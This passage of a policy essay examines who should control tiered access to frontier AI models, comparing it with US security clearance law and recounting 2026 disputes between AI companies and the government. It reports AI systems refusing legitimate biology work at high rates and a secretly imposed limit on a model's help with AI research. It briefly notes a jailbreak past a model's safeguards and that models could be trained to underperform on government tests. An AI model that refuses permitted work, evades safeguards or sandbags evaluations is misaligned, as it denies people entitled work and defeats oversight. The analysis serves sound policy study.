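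An applicant who loses has 15 days to give notice of an appeal to a board of other judges, which looks for errors and doesn't accept new evidence. After a final refusal, she generally has to wait a year before applying again. The hearings office publishes its decisions with the names removed, so a lawyer can look up how judges treated earlier applicants with similar debts or relatives abroad.

Government employees and members of the armed forces have traditionally had a weaker version of this. They can reply in writing and appear before a judge, but the judge only recommends an outcome, and an appeals board decides.

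Few applicants receive a statement of reasons. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) examines the records of 976,858 people who worked for the US Navy Department between 2017 and 2019. Of the 420,600 whose cases came up for a decision, 5,825 (1.4%) received a statement of reasons and 2,252 (0.5%) ended with a denial or revocation. Some of the difference is probably people who left their jobs or whose cases were still open, but having more than twice as many statements as final refusals suggests that a statement often doesn't lead to a refusal. The figures also suggest that careful appeals are affordable, since so few people need one.

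### The rights and their limits

Contractors owe their hearings largely to William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and executive at a company that worked for the Navy. The government revoked his clearance in 1953 over alleged communist associations, partly on the word of informants he never saw or questioned. He lost his job and became a draftsman on about a quarter of his old salary. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had authorized the Defense Department to take away someone's livelihood in this way. It did not decide whether the Constitution would allow it if they had. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order that gave contractors a statement of reasons and, with exceptions, the right to question witnesses.

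*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) set the main limit on appeals of clearance decisions. The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State, citing criminal convictions and past drinking, and then fired him because his job required one. Egan asked the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, to review the refusal. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but could not review the refusal itself. It noted that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and reasoned that deciding whether to trust Egan meant predicting his future conduct, which was the executive branch's responsibility.

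Later that year, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court did let a gay man whom the CIA had dismissed bring constitutional claims. Judges can therefore sometimes consider whether an agency violated the Constitution, but they will rarely review its judgment of a person.

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, extended basic protections to applicants across the government. An agency must explain a refusal in as much detail as national security permits and release the supporting documents that freedom-of-information law would make available. Applicants can hire a lawyer, reply, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But an agency head can withhold any of these protections by certifying that providing it would damage national security, and the order creates no right that a court can enforce. In March 2025 President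 Trump directed agencies to revoke the clearances of more than a dozen named people, including Joe Biden and the lawyer Mark Zaid, without the usual steps.

The security clearance system's protections are real for an ordinary engineer with a debt problem but much weaker for anyone the president personally distrusts. An AI company could copy the protections for ordinary cases fairly cheaply.

### Eight months for a decision

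The latest official figures for contractors, which the recruitment site ClearanceJobs reports, are averages over all cases:

| | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |

For both Secret and Top Secret clearances, the government now takes longer to decide than to investigate. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives earlier figures of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. These are lower than the later ones, but they leave out the slowest tenth of cases, whose applicants have the best reason to complain. The two sets therefore can't show how much the wait has changed.

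Even the official data may be unreliable. A December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times to be inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job board's blog.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80% of the workers going through vetting can start before the final decision, after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and a few key records. That estimate is rough because only about half of the agencies had sent in data.

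Delays can also affect people who already have a clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but now it checks their records continuously and follows up on alerts. According to the council, the number of alerts waiting for an investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. An unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract, and contractors complain that the government has no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. Anthropic's monitoring could create the same problem if it flagged a tester's account and the review took weeks.

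Anthropic is much faster at the start. In October it aimed to send applicants a decision, or a request for more information, within seven business days. Speed matters because AISI's tests suggest that the lead over open models is only about four to seven months. If approval took as long as a Top Secret clearance, open models would catch up before it was finished. A quick provisional decision followed by a careful review therefore makes more sense for AI access than a slow, thorough one. Anthropic already does something like this when it lets organizations use a lower tier while they wait for a higher one.

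### Gay applicants, race and foreign ties

A 1953 order by President Eisenhower listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for judging federal workers a security risk. Agencies used it to dismiss or reject thousands of gay men and lesbians. The usual argument was that foreign spies could blackmail them. This was partly circular, since exposure was so dangerous largely because the government would fire them. Around 1990, researchers at the Defense Department's own personnel security center found no good evidence that gay people were less trustworthy. The department was still investigating gay applicants more than others at the time, and a federal appeals court allowed this in 1990. President Clinton's 1995 order banned agencies from treating sexual orientation as a reason for concern.

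The criterion for exclusion was wrong, so hearings and appeals alone would not have solved the problem. An agency could have applied it consistently, with accurate facts and a hearing for each person, and still have reached a bad result every time. The remedy was to test the criterion against evidence, which took decades. Companies that treat an applicant's country or employer as a sign of risk also need to check whether it predicts risk.

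There is little evidence on racial disparities in security clearances. RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2021) points out that the government doesn't record race during the clearance process, so nobody can measure disparities without linking clearance files to hiring records. RAND identified several ways that bias could enter, including the weight that adjudicators give to debts, drug use and criminal records. RAND's *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* found that vetting staff get training on cognitive bias but no training module on dealing with applicants from diverse backgrounds.

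Lo and colleagues did make the link for the Navy Department and found almost no differences. The share of people who received a statement of reasons was 1.3% for Black and Asian personnel, 1.4% for white, Hispanic and multiracial personnel, and 1.6% for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Service members born in Muslim-majority countries, or in countries with a high terrorism risk, did no worse than others. The one exception was that Native women were about 21% more likely than white women to have some negative outcome. That could easily be chance, because the researchers made about 60 such comparisons and would expect around three to look significant even with no real differences.

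These results are encouraging, but they show oddly little difference between groups. Debts and criminal records are not spread evenly across American society, and foreign influence is one of the 13 guidelines, so some differences would be unsurprising even if adjudicators were unbiased. The study also found no significant difference in statements of reasons between sailors, reservists, civilians and contractors. An error in matching personnel records to security records would have produced much the same pattern. Repeating the study in another department would help to check this.

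The study also didn't cover how long cases took or how appeals turned out, so it can't show whether people with foreign relatives waited longer for a favorable decision. Foreign ties have limited some careers. Until 2023 the State Department could clear a diplomat but bar them from working on a country where it thought they had risky ties. Andy Kim, a Korean American who later became a US senator, learned while working at the department that it had barred him from Korean issues, although he had never asked to work on them.

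### The six rules applied to AI access

The table applies Leventhal's rules to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and to the US government's choice of trusted partners, the organizations that get early access to new models. It covers only the published rules, and staff may treat applicants better or worse than those rules require.

| Rule | Anthropic's program | Government partner list |
|---|---|---|
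| Consistency | Partly met: published evidence requirements, but Glasswing members skipped the new review | Unclear: no public criteria |
| Freedom from bias | Unclear: no published rule on conflicts of interest | Unclear |
| Accuracy | Unclear: prefers evidence it can check, but publishes no error rates | Unclear |
| Correctability | Mostly fails: applicants can reapply, but have no stated appeal | Fails so far: no public route for appeals |
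| Representation | Partly met: applicants describe their work, but can't answer a proposed refusal | Mostly fails: open-source developers had little part in the preview |
| Ethics | Mostly met: discloses data retention and warns of wrong blocks | Unclear |

Anthropic's access decisions could be biased because it sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, and also decides whether other companies that sell scanners can use its strongest models for clients. There is no sign that it has refused a competitor for commercial reasons, but a refused competitor has no way to rule this out. Anthropic could reduce this concern by publishing a rule that keeps its sales staff out of these decisions.

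Another problem with the joint review for Specialized Access is that Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if it and the US government disagree. A power company that is refused access might not know which of them turned it down, or which to contact about a mistake.

OpenAI's published rules are harder to judge because there are fewer of them. Its biology program requires a service agreement, a test that is easy to apply consistently but is poor evidence of whether a laboratory is safe.

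Accuracy also matters before anyone applies for special access, because people need it mainly when the ordinary safeguards block their work. Wintermute (2026) and 15 co-authors gave AI systems 61 legitimate biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of models and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as hazardous work. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model began reasoning about the task. Whether a biologist needs special access therefore depends a lot on which system she uses. Anthropic has acknowledged that it knowingly accepted many wrong blocks in biology because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. That choice is defensible, but it makes a reliable way to correct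 mistakes more important.

The rule on ethics covers honesty, and Anthropic clearly broke it in one case, by secretly limiting Fable 5's help with AI research. Goldman (2026) reported that the company dropped the secrecy the day after releasing the model. A secret limit also breaks the rule on correctability, because people can't appeal a restriction they don't know about.

### The government's list

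The government's process is far more obscure. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes the company objecting to "this kind of government access process" as a long-term default. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread confusion about trusted-partner status, which it suggests may be one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America.

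The White House finished a framework for testing the most advanced models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read it, and that a coalition from both left and right wanted it published. Large AI companies could therefore prepare for rules that their smaller rivals couldn't see.

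Secrecy can be justified when refusing a particular firm. Intelligence agencies may know that the firm has links to a hostile state, and telling the firm could expose the source. But this is a weak reason to hide the general criteria. The government publishes its 13 clearance guidelines and still protects its informants.

The same distinction would help companies decide what to tell refused applicants. If a testing firm fails because it registered only eight months ago, telling it so reveals nothing sensitive, since the one-year rule is already public. If the provider has a confidential tip about one of the firm's directors, it could withhold the details and have a reviewer who took no part in the first decision examine the tip. Most honest applicants who are refused probably fail to meet a public requirement. For them, a fair process could be as simple as a sentence naming the missing requirement,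 a week to reply, and a different person to read the reply.

### What people think of restricted AI access

No published survey seems to have asked the public, scientists or security workers whether restricted access to AI models is fair, though a few have asked similar questions.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters. They preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. This suggests some discomfort with companies setting the rules alone. The results don't show whether voters would want officials to choose a company's customers, which is a different power from setting safety standards. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) draws on a poll of 1,690 adults that month, which asked who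 should have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies. That question is also about control over models rather than who gets to use them.

Greenberg reports in *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk* that the security firm CybaVerse surveyed 141 security workers at a London trade fair in June. Of these, 87% agreed that advanced AI could increase their organization's exposure to cyber risk, and 68% weren't confident that they had the resources to keep up with patching. People with these worries might want access themselves or want nobody to have it.

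For now, complaints are the only evidence of how fair people find these programs, and many of them are about procedure. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a letter that more than 100 security experts signed when the government cut off foreign users in June. They asked for the restriction to be lifted and for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing risks in future. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher complains that small labs often can't get an enterprise account for administrative or funding reasons, and that "biology is being monopolized". In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a scientist who answered a call by Nigeria's government for Lassa fever vaccines accepts that safeguards are important but asks whether a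 model could ever recognize a good intention.

Complaints are a biased sample. Someone whose application went through quickly has little reason to post about it, and people who never applied because they expected a refusal may not post either. The signatories of the June letter also included leaders from large companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, whose views may differ from a freelance tester's.

A provider could get better evidence fairly easily by having an outside researcher put Tyler's questions to a random sample of both accepted and refused applicants, whose email addresses it already has. The US government has sponsored similar work on clearances. In *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) interviewed people involved in the process and attended industry listening sessions to learn how applicants experience it. For AI access, the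 refused applicants would be the most useful to ask. If those who received a clear reason found the process much fairer than those who didn't, the provider would know that giving clear reasons, which takes little effort, was worthwhile. It would still need to check separately whether the refusals were right.

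## Who has the right to set the tiers

An applicant who is refused access may get clear reasons and a prompt appeal, but can still ask why this company or government has the right to decide. In April 2026, Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview. By July, according to press reports, US officials were deciding who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models, and had published no rules for doing so.

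### Legal authority, moral right and public belief

An AI company has broad legal authority to set access tiers, because a business can usually turn customers away unless doing so breaks discrimination or competition law. A federal agency needs a statute or a constitutional power behind each order.

A moral right to decide is different from a legal one. Eisenhower's 1953 order gave agencies legal grounds to dismiss gay employees, but few people would now say that they had a moral right to do it. Philosophers disagree about where such a right comes from. Joseph Raz argued that an authority has a claim on people if following it would help them act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. Many democratic theorists reply that people also need some control over whoever decides for them. An AI company with excellent engineers could meet Raz's condition but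 not the democratic one, while an elected government that knows little about AI could do the opposite.

Surveys can measure who the public believes has the right to decide, but not whether that belief is correct. American voters' preference for government-led safety standards, for example, doesn't prove them right.

Setting a tier involves judging which abilities are dangerous, writing the criteria for access, and checking whether a particular applicant meets them. Whoever is best qualified to do one of these may be poorly qualified to do another.

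### The case for companies

A company knows its own model best. It can test what the model does with the safeguards off and see how users try to get around them. It can also change a classifier or suspend an account within hours. And it will take much of the blame if a customer uses the model to attack a hospital, so it is reasonable to let the company refuse customers it doesn't trust.

A company's refusal is also milder than a government's ban, because the customer can go to a competitor. The difference is smaller when only two or three companies sell anything comparable.

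The main objection to letting a company set the tiers is that it profits from the access it rations. It has reason to favor large customers, and neither the people it refuses nor the people a leak would harm can vote its executives out. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein quotes a June 2026 essay in which even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky. Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

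### The case for governments

A government answers to voters, legislators and courts. Its intelligence agencies may know that an innocent-looking applicant is a front for a hostile state, which no company could learn from a business register. The government also doesn't earn money from selling access, and it has a duty to people who aren't customers of any company.

These advantages depend on how a government behaves. If officials choose in secret, voters can't hold them to account, and a political motive can replace a commercial one. The Trump administration's history with Anthropic gives grounds for this worry. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its models, the administration labeled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge later found this unconstitutional.

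The government has nothing to sell, but it can still have an interest in how the tiers are set. It was using Mythos itself in the spring and was reportedly worried about its own share of the computing power.

Expertise is another weak point. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies defend their networks, was absent from the government's latest AI security project.

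### April to June: from a company's list to an executive order

At first the government influenced access informally. At the start of May, The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reported that the White House objected to a wider release of Mythos. The administration had not yet issued any order on the subject. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing.

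In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, Trump gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which are "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

- ask the government whether its model is covered;
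- give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to select those partners.

The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These are largely the organizations that companies had left out when they chose who got access. On paper, the government considered distributive fairness as well as security.

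Two clauses near the end of the order limit its legal force. Under one, nothing in the section on models authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing them. Under the other, the order gives nobody rights they can enforce in court, so an organization missing from the list of trusted partners can't sue under it.

The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It also warns that a voluntary scheme could have gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

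### The June letters

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, according to PBS News. That day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

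Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline, so a small group regained access to the version with fewer safeguards while the public still couldn't use the safer one. This makes some sense, because a way around Fable's safeguards matters when anyone can try it, but vetted partners already used Mythos with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

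At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Objections came from both parties. O'Brien quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complaining that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access endangered the president's own strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

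Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick did not define either condition or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers whose businesses had depended on the models had no part in the deal.

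### July onward: who approves the partners

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now dictating which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, takes the report to mean that the government had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

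A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and told reporters that any cooperation was voluntary, according to Quartz (2026). Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* gives the fuller statement that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The two accounts cover slightly different subjects. CNBC's sources described who was on the lists, while the official described when and how widely companies release their models. OpenAI's June statement touches on both. It wrote that it had started with a limited release at the government's request and had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. That could mean that it sought approval or only that it sent a list. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two models, so it might not have seen much difference between the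 two.

The administration showed the finished framework to invited companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of the contents. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security storage, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed logs of who did. Several officials would share the review, so no single office would be in charge. These precautions address leakage through the reviewers, which is a real danger when outsiders handle an unreleased model. The plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

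The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. By December the government had a formal role in at least one company's program. It now reviews every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access jointly with the company.

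### The legal basis of the June letter

The Commerce Department sends an "is informed" letter to notify one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department uses such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, often before it writes a public rule. But a letter covering every foreign person in the world had no precedent.

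Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. Lutnick also cited a regulation against exports that could end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

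The second provision is narrower than the letter. It concerns the intelligence services of listed countries, so it would support a ban on users in those countries and perhaps on intermediaries likely to pass the technology on. Lutnick's requirement also covered users such as a Canadian nurse or a Japanese bank. The first provision is broader, but it only lets Commerce control exports of the technology, so the department has to show that using a model over the internet is an export.

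For years the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions that took this position, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress in June, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it.

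Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how the deemed export rule applies to foreigners inside the United States. The rule applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code to them. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. A person who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

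Commerce could reply that a chatbot's answers are enough to count as a release, because a rival can use a large number of them for distillation. This is a reasonable worry, and Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies doing it. But export law already deals with a similar case. The deemed export rule covers the source code that programmers write but not object code, the mostly unreadable form that computers run. It leaves object code out even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation would make a chatbot's answers one.

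Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, such as an explanation of how to build a controlled item. The release would then be obvious, since the user has the answer. This theory would also be much narrower, because most answers contain no such technology, and Lutnick's letter was about the models themselves. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at Commerce, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo.

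The government could have looked to other laws. The Treasury already bars some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia, but the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The bureau's chip rule of November 2026 covered remote use by a more conventional method, requiring a license before the chips go to the data center. No similar method is available for a model that never leaves its American servers.

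Commerce's legal case therefore looks weak, though no court has settled it. That is little evidence about whether the order was wise, because a government can lack the legal power to do something sensible. The usual remedy is to ask the legislature for that power.

### The customer who sued

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawsuits, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction to block enforcement. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that a model's answers are informational materials.

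The export statute exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. That probably explains why Legion challenged the Commerce Department's power to act at all. A claim that the department had acted unreasonably would have been much harder to bring.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, and no ruling on the merits seems to have followed. Courts usually drop a case when the order it challenges has been withdrawn, but they can continue if the government remains free to do the same thing again. Lutnick had explicitly kept that freedom, so Legion had some reason to continue the case. Without a ruling, Commerce can use the same legal theory against the next model.

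### The government's security case

On 12 June, officials could not know how much of Mythos 5's ability people could reach by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, or who else had found the method. Unlike an attack, an order could be reversed, and officials later lifted this one. Even Mayer Brown, which doubts the order's legal basis, accepts that public evidence of the models' offensive abilities supports the concern about foreign military intelligence.

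Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the government makes its own risk assessments and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside Commerce. He acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which would review a license application, had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

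Anthropic answered that weaker models could find the same flaws the researchers had found. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order. These objections are serious but not decisive, because a weak model can match a strong one on an easy task. The test showed that this demonstration was harmless, but not how far the same method could go. Assessing the method itself would have been more useful, and outsiders can't tell whether the government did so.

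The order is harder to defend as a response to either of the risks behind it. If the problem was a hole in Fable's safeguards, Americans could exploit it too, so barring foreigners was the wrong restriction. If the problem was Chinese or Russian intelligence, a ban on those countries would have been narrower. Officials could defend the wider ban by pointing out that spies hide behind companies in other countries, but spies can hide behind American companies too. The order also took the models away from American defenders, at least for two weeks.

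The pressure may have done some good. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce testing center agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic might have fixed the vulnerability without the pressure, but probably with less outside testing.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is among the harshest criticisms of the administration's approach, but it concedes that the restriction on Mythos "may have been legitimate". It objects to a president having this power with so few checks.

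### Why critics call the framework a license

A license is permission that someone must get before acting, with a penalty for acting without it. The executive order does not create a license requirement, but critics argue that the government imposed one in practice by punishing a company that released a model without the government's agreement and then asking the next company to hold back. OpenAI delayed its full launch until July, when the administration approved it.

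Kessler more or less confirmed the threat when Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

On a strict reading, the June letter does not contradict the order's promise not to create a license, although the Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction. The promise covers only what that section of the order authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce claimed to act under one of those powers. But a developer reading the order on 2 June would reasonably have concluded that it could release a model without permission, and ten days later that conclusion turned out to be unsafe to rely on.

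Conner wrote both the Center's article and the October list of open questions, so the two are not independent. But the same view also comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in late June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements of Trump's order. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become involuntary licensing.

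In some ways this arrangement is worse for companies than a real license.

| | Ordinary export license | Frontier models since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for permission | Stated in regulations | Not stated, but OpenAI waited for it |
| Criteria | Published | Unpublished, and partly classified |
| Who reviews | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy | Several officials, with no single office in charge |
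| Time limit | Normally 90 days | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model |
| Appeal | Within Commerce | None announced |

The shorter time limit is an advantage when open models are only months behind, but an exporter who wants a license can read the rules before applying.

### What secret criteria mean for those left out

A bank that isn't on the trusted partner list can't find out whether it failed a test, was left out because the number of partners was capped, or was never considered. It therefore doesn't know whether to improve its security, apply again or give up.

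Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to disprove. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders can't check whether it has.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any other government could qualify as a trusted partner. European officials, who had already waited months for Mythos, could not plan around a rule they hadn't read. According to Fortune (2026), smaller AI developers complained that they did not know the threshold at which the government would want to review their models.

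The NSA has a reason to hide its exact hacking tests, since a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would not create that problem.

### A statute with published criteria

Congress could settle who has legal authority by passing a law. The Center for American Progress suggests giving the executive branch a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, if it discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Congress might also be able to override the restriction. Two early bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, deal with parts of this.

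Unlike a private letter, a statute would apply to every developer and give a refused company written rules it could hold the government to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the June letter did not apply to every developer. Any licensing of published weights might conflict with the First Amendment, since courts could treat weights as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers this unsettled and recommends building in free-speech protections regardless.

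The administration has not been eager to regulate. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulation in October (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*). They have a point about speed, since a threshold that Congress wrote in April would have been out of date by autumn. A law would therefore have to set the procedure and leave the technical numbers to an agency.

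A law also can't include criteria that nobody has worked out. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are developing a shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is, modeled on the one security teams use for software flaws. If it works, officials could set a score above which they would step in. Commerce could do something similar without Congress by publishing a temporary control with technical limits, as Mayer Brown suggests, although that would rest on the same disputed powers as the letter.

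### Independent review

An outside reviewer with a security clearance could check the government's choices while the list stays secret. The reviewer could compare accepted and refused applicants, look for similar firms that got different answers, and publish only the totals. This would be quicker than passing a statute and would reassure refused firms more than another official statement.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Amodei's proposal also relies on third-party assessment.

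The reviewer has to be independent of both the government and the developer. The testing center that approved Anthropic's new safeguards is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the models restricted. It could reassure the department but was less able to judge whether the department had overreacted. A private auditor that Anthropic pays is independent of Commerce but not of Anthropic. Each reviewer also needs access to the models, which makes it another organization that could leak, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that reviewers will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

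### Courts

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a separate case, but it shows that a court can overturn a government designation and that this can take months. Judge Rita Lin struck down the administration's labeling of the company as a supply-chain risk on 27 August, about six months after it was imposed, as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she called the record the government had produced to justify its actions "slim".

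In September a divided appeals court in Washington reached nearly the opposite result in a parallel case. It held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to keep Claude out of its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

A restricted model stays ahead of open ones for about six months, so a company that wins back access after that gains little, unless a judge grants a temporary order early on. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess a judgment that someone is a security risk, as the security clearance cases show. They are better at deciding whether an agency had the power it claimed, so a lawsuit is more likely to limit what the next secretary of commerce can do than to get a bank quick access to Mythos.

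### International arrangements

Legislators, auditors and judges in the United States would all answer to Americans, but most of the people affected by these tiers live elsewhere. An agreement between governments could give those people some say in how the tiers are set.

The nearest precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries keep a common list of dual-use goods to control. The list is public, and each country applies it through its own laws. In 2013 the members added some hacking tools. Security researchers protested that the wording would also stop them from sharing software flaws across borders for companies to fix, and in 2017 the members added exceptions for this. So the people affected could read the rule, object and get it changed, but the change took four years. The arrangement also works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change.

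A smaller group of allies could move faster by recognizing each other's checks. If Britain or the EU had vetted a hospital's security team, an American company could admit it without vetting it again. This would help with judging foreign documents and institutions, the part of vetting that Americans do worst. It would not give those allies equal power, because as long as the models run under US law, the Commerce Department could still send a letter cutting off everyone they had approved.

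## How restricted capabilities get out

Tiered access works only while approved users alone can get the restricted capabilities. An outsider can get access to the model, a copy of its weights, dangerous output, or a rival model trained on its answers. A provider can take back some of these but not others.

| What gets out | Who has to fail | How long the outsider keeps it | Can the provider withdraw it? |
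|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | A user or supplier who shares or loses a login | Until someone notices | Yes, by closing the account or replacing the key |
| Weights | The developer, or anyone else who holds a copy | Indefinitely | No |
| Dangerous outputs, such as an exploit | A vetted user, or someone they trusted with the output | Until the people at risk have installed a patch | No, but a patch makes the exploit useless |
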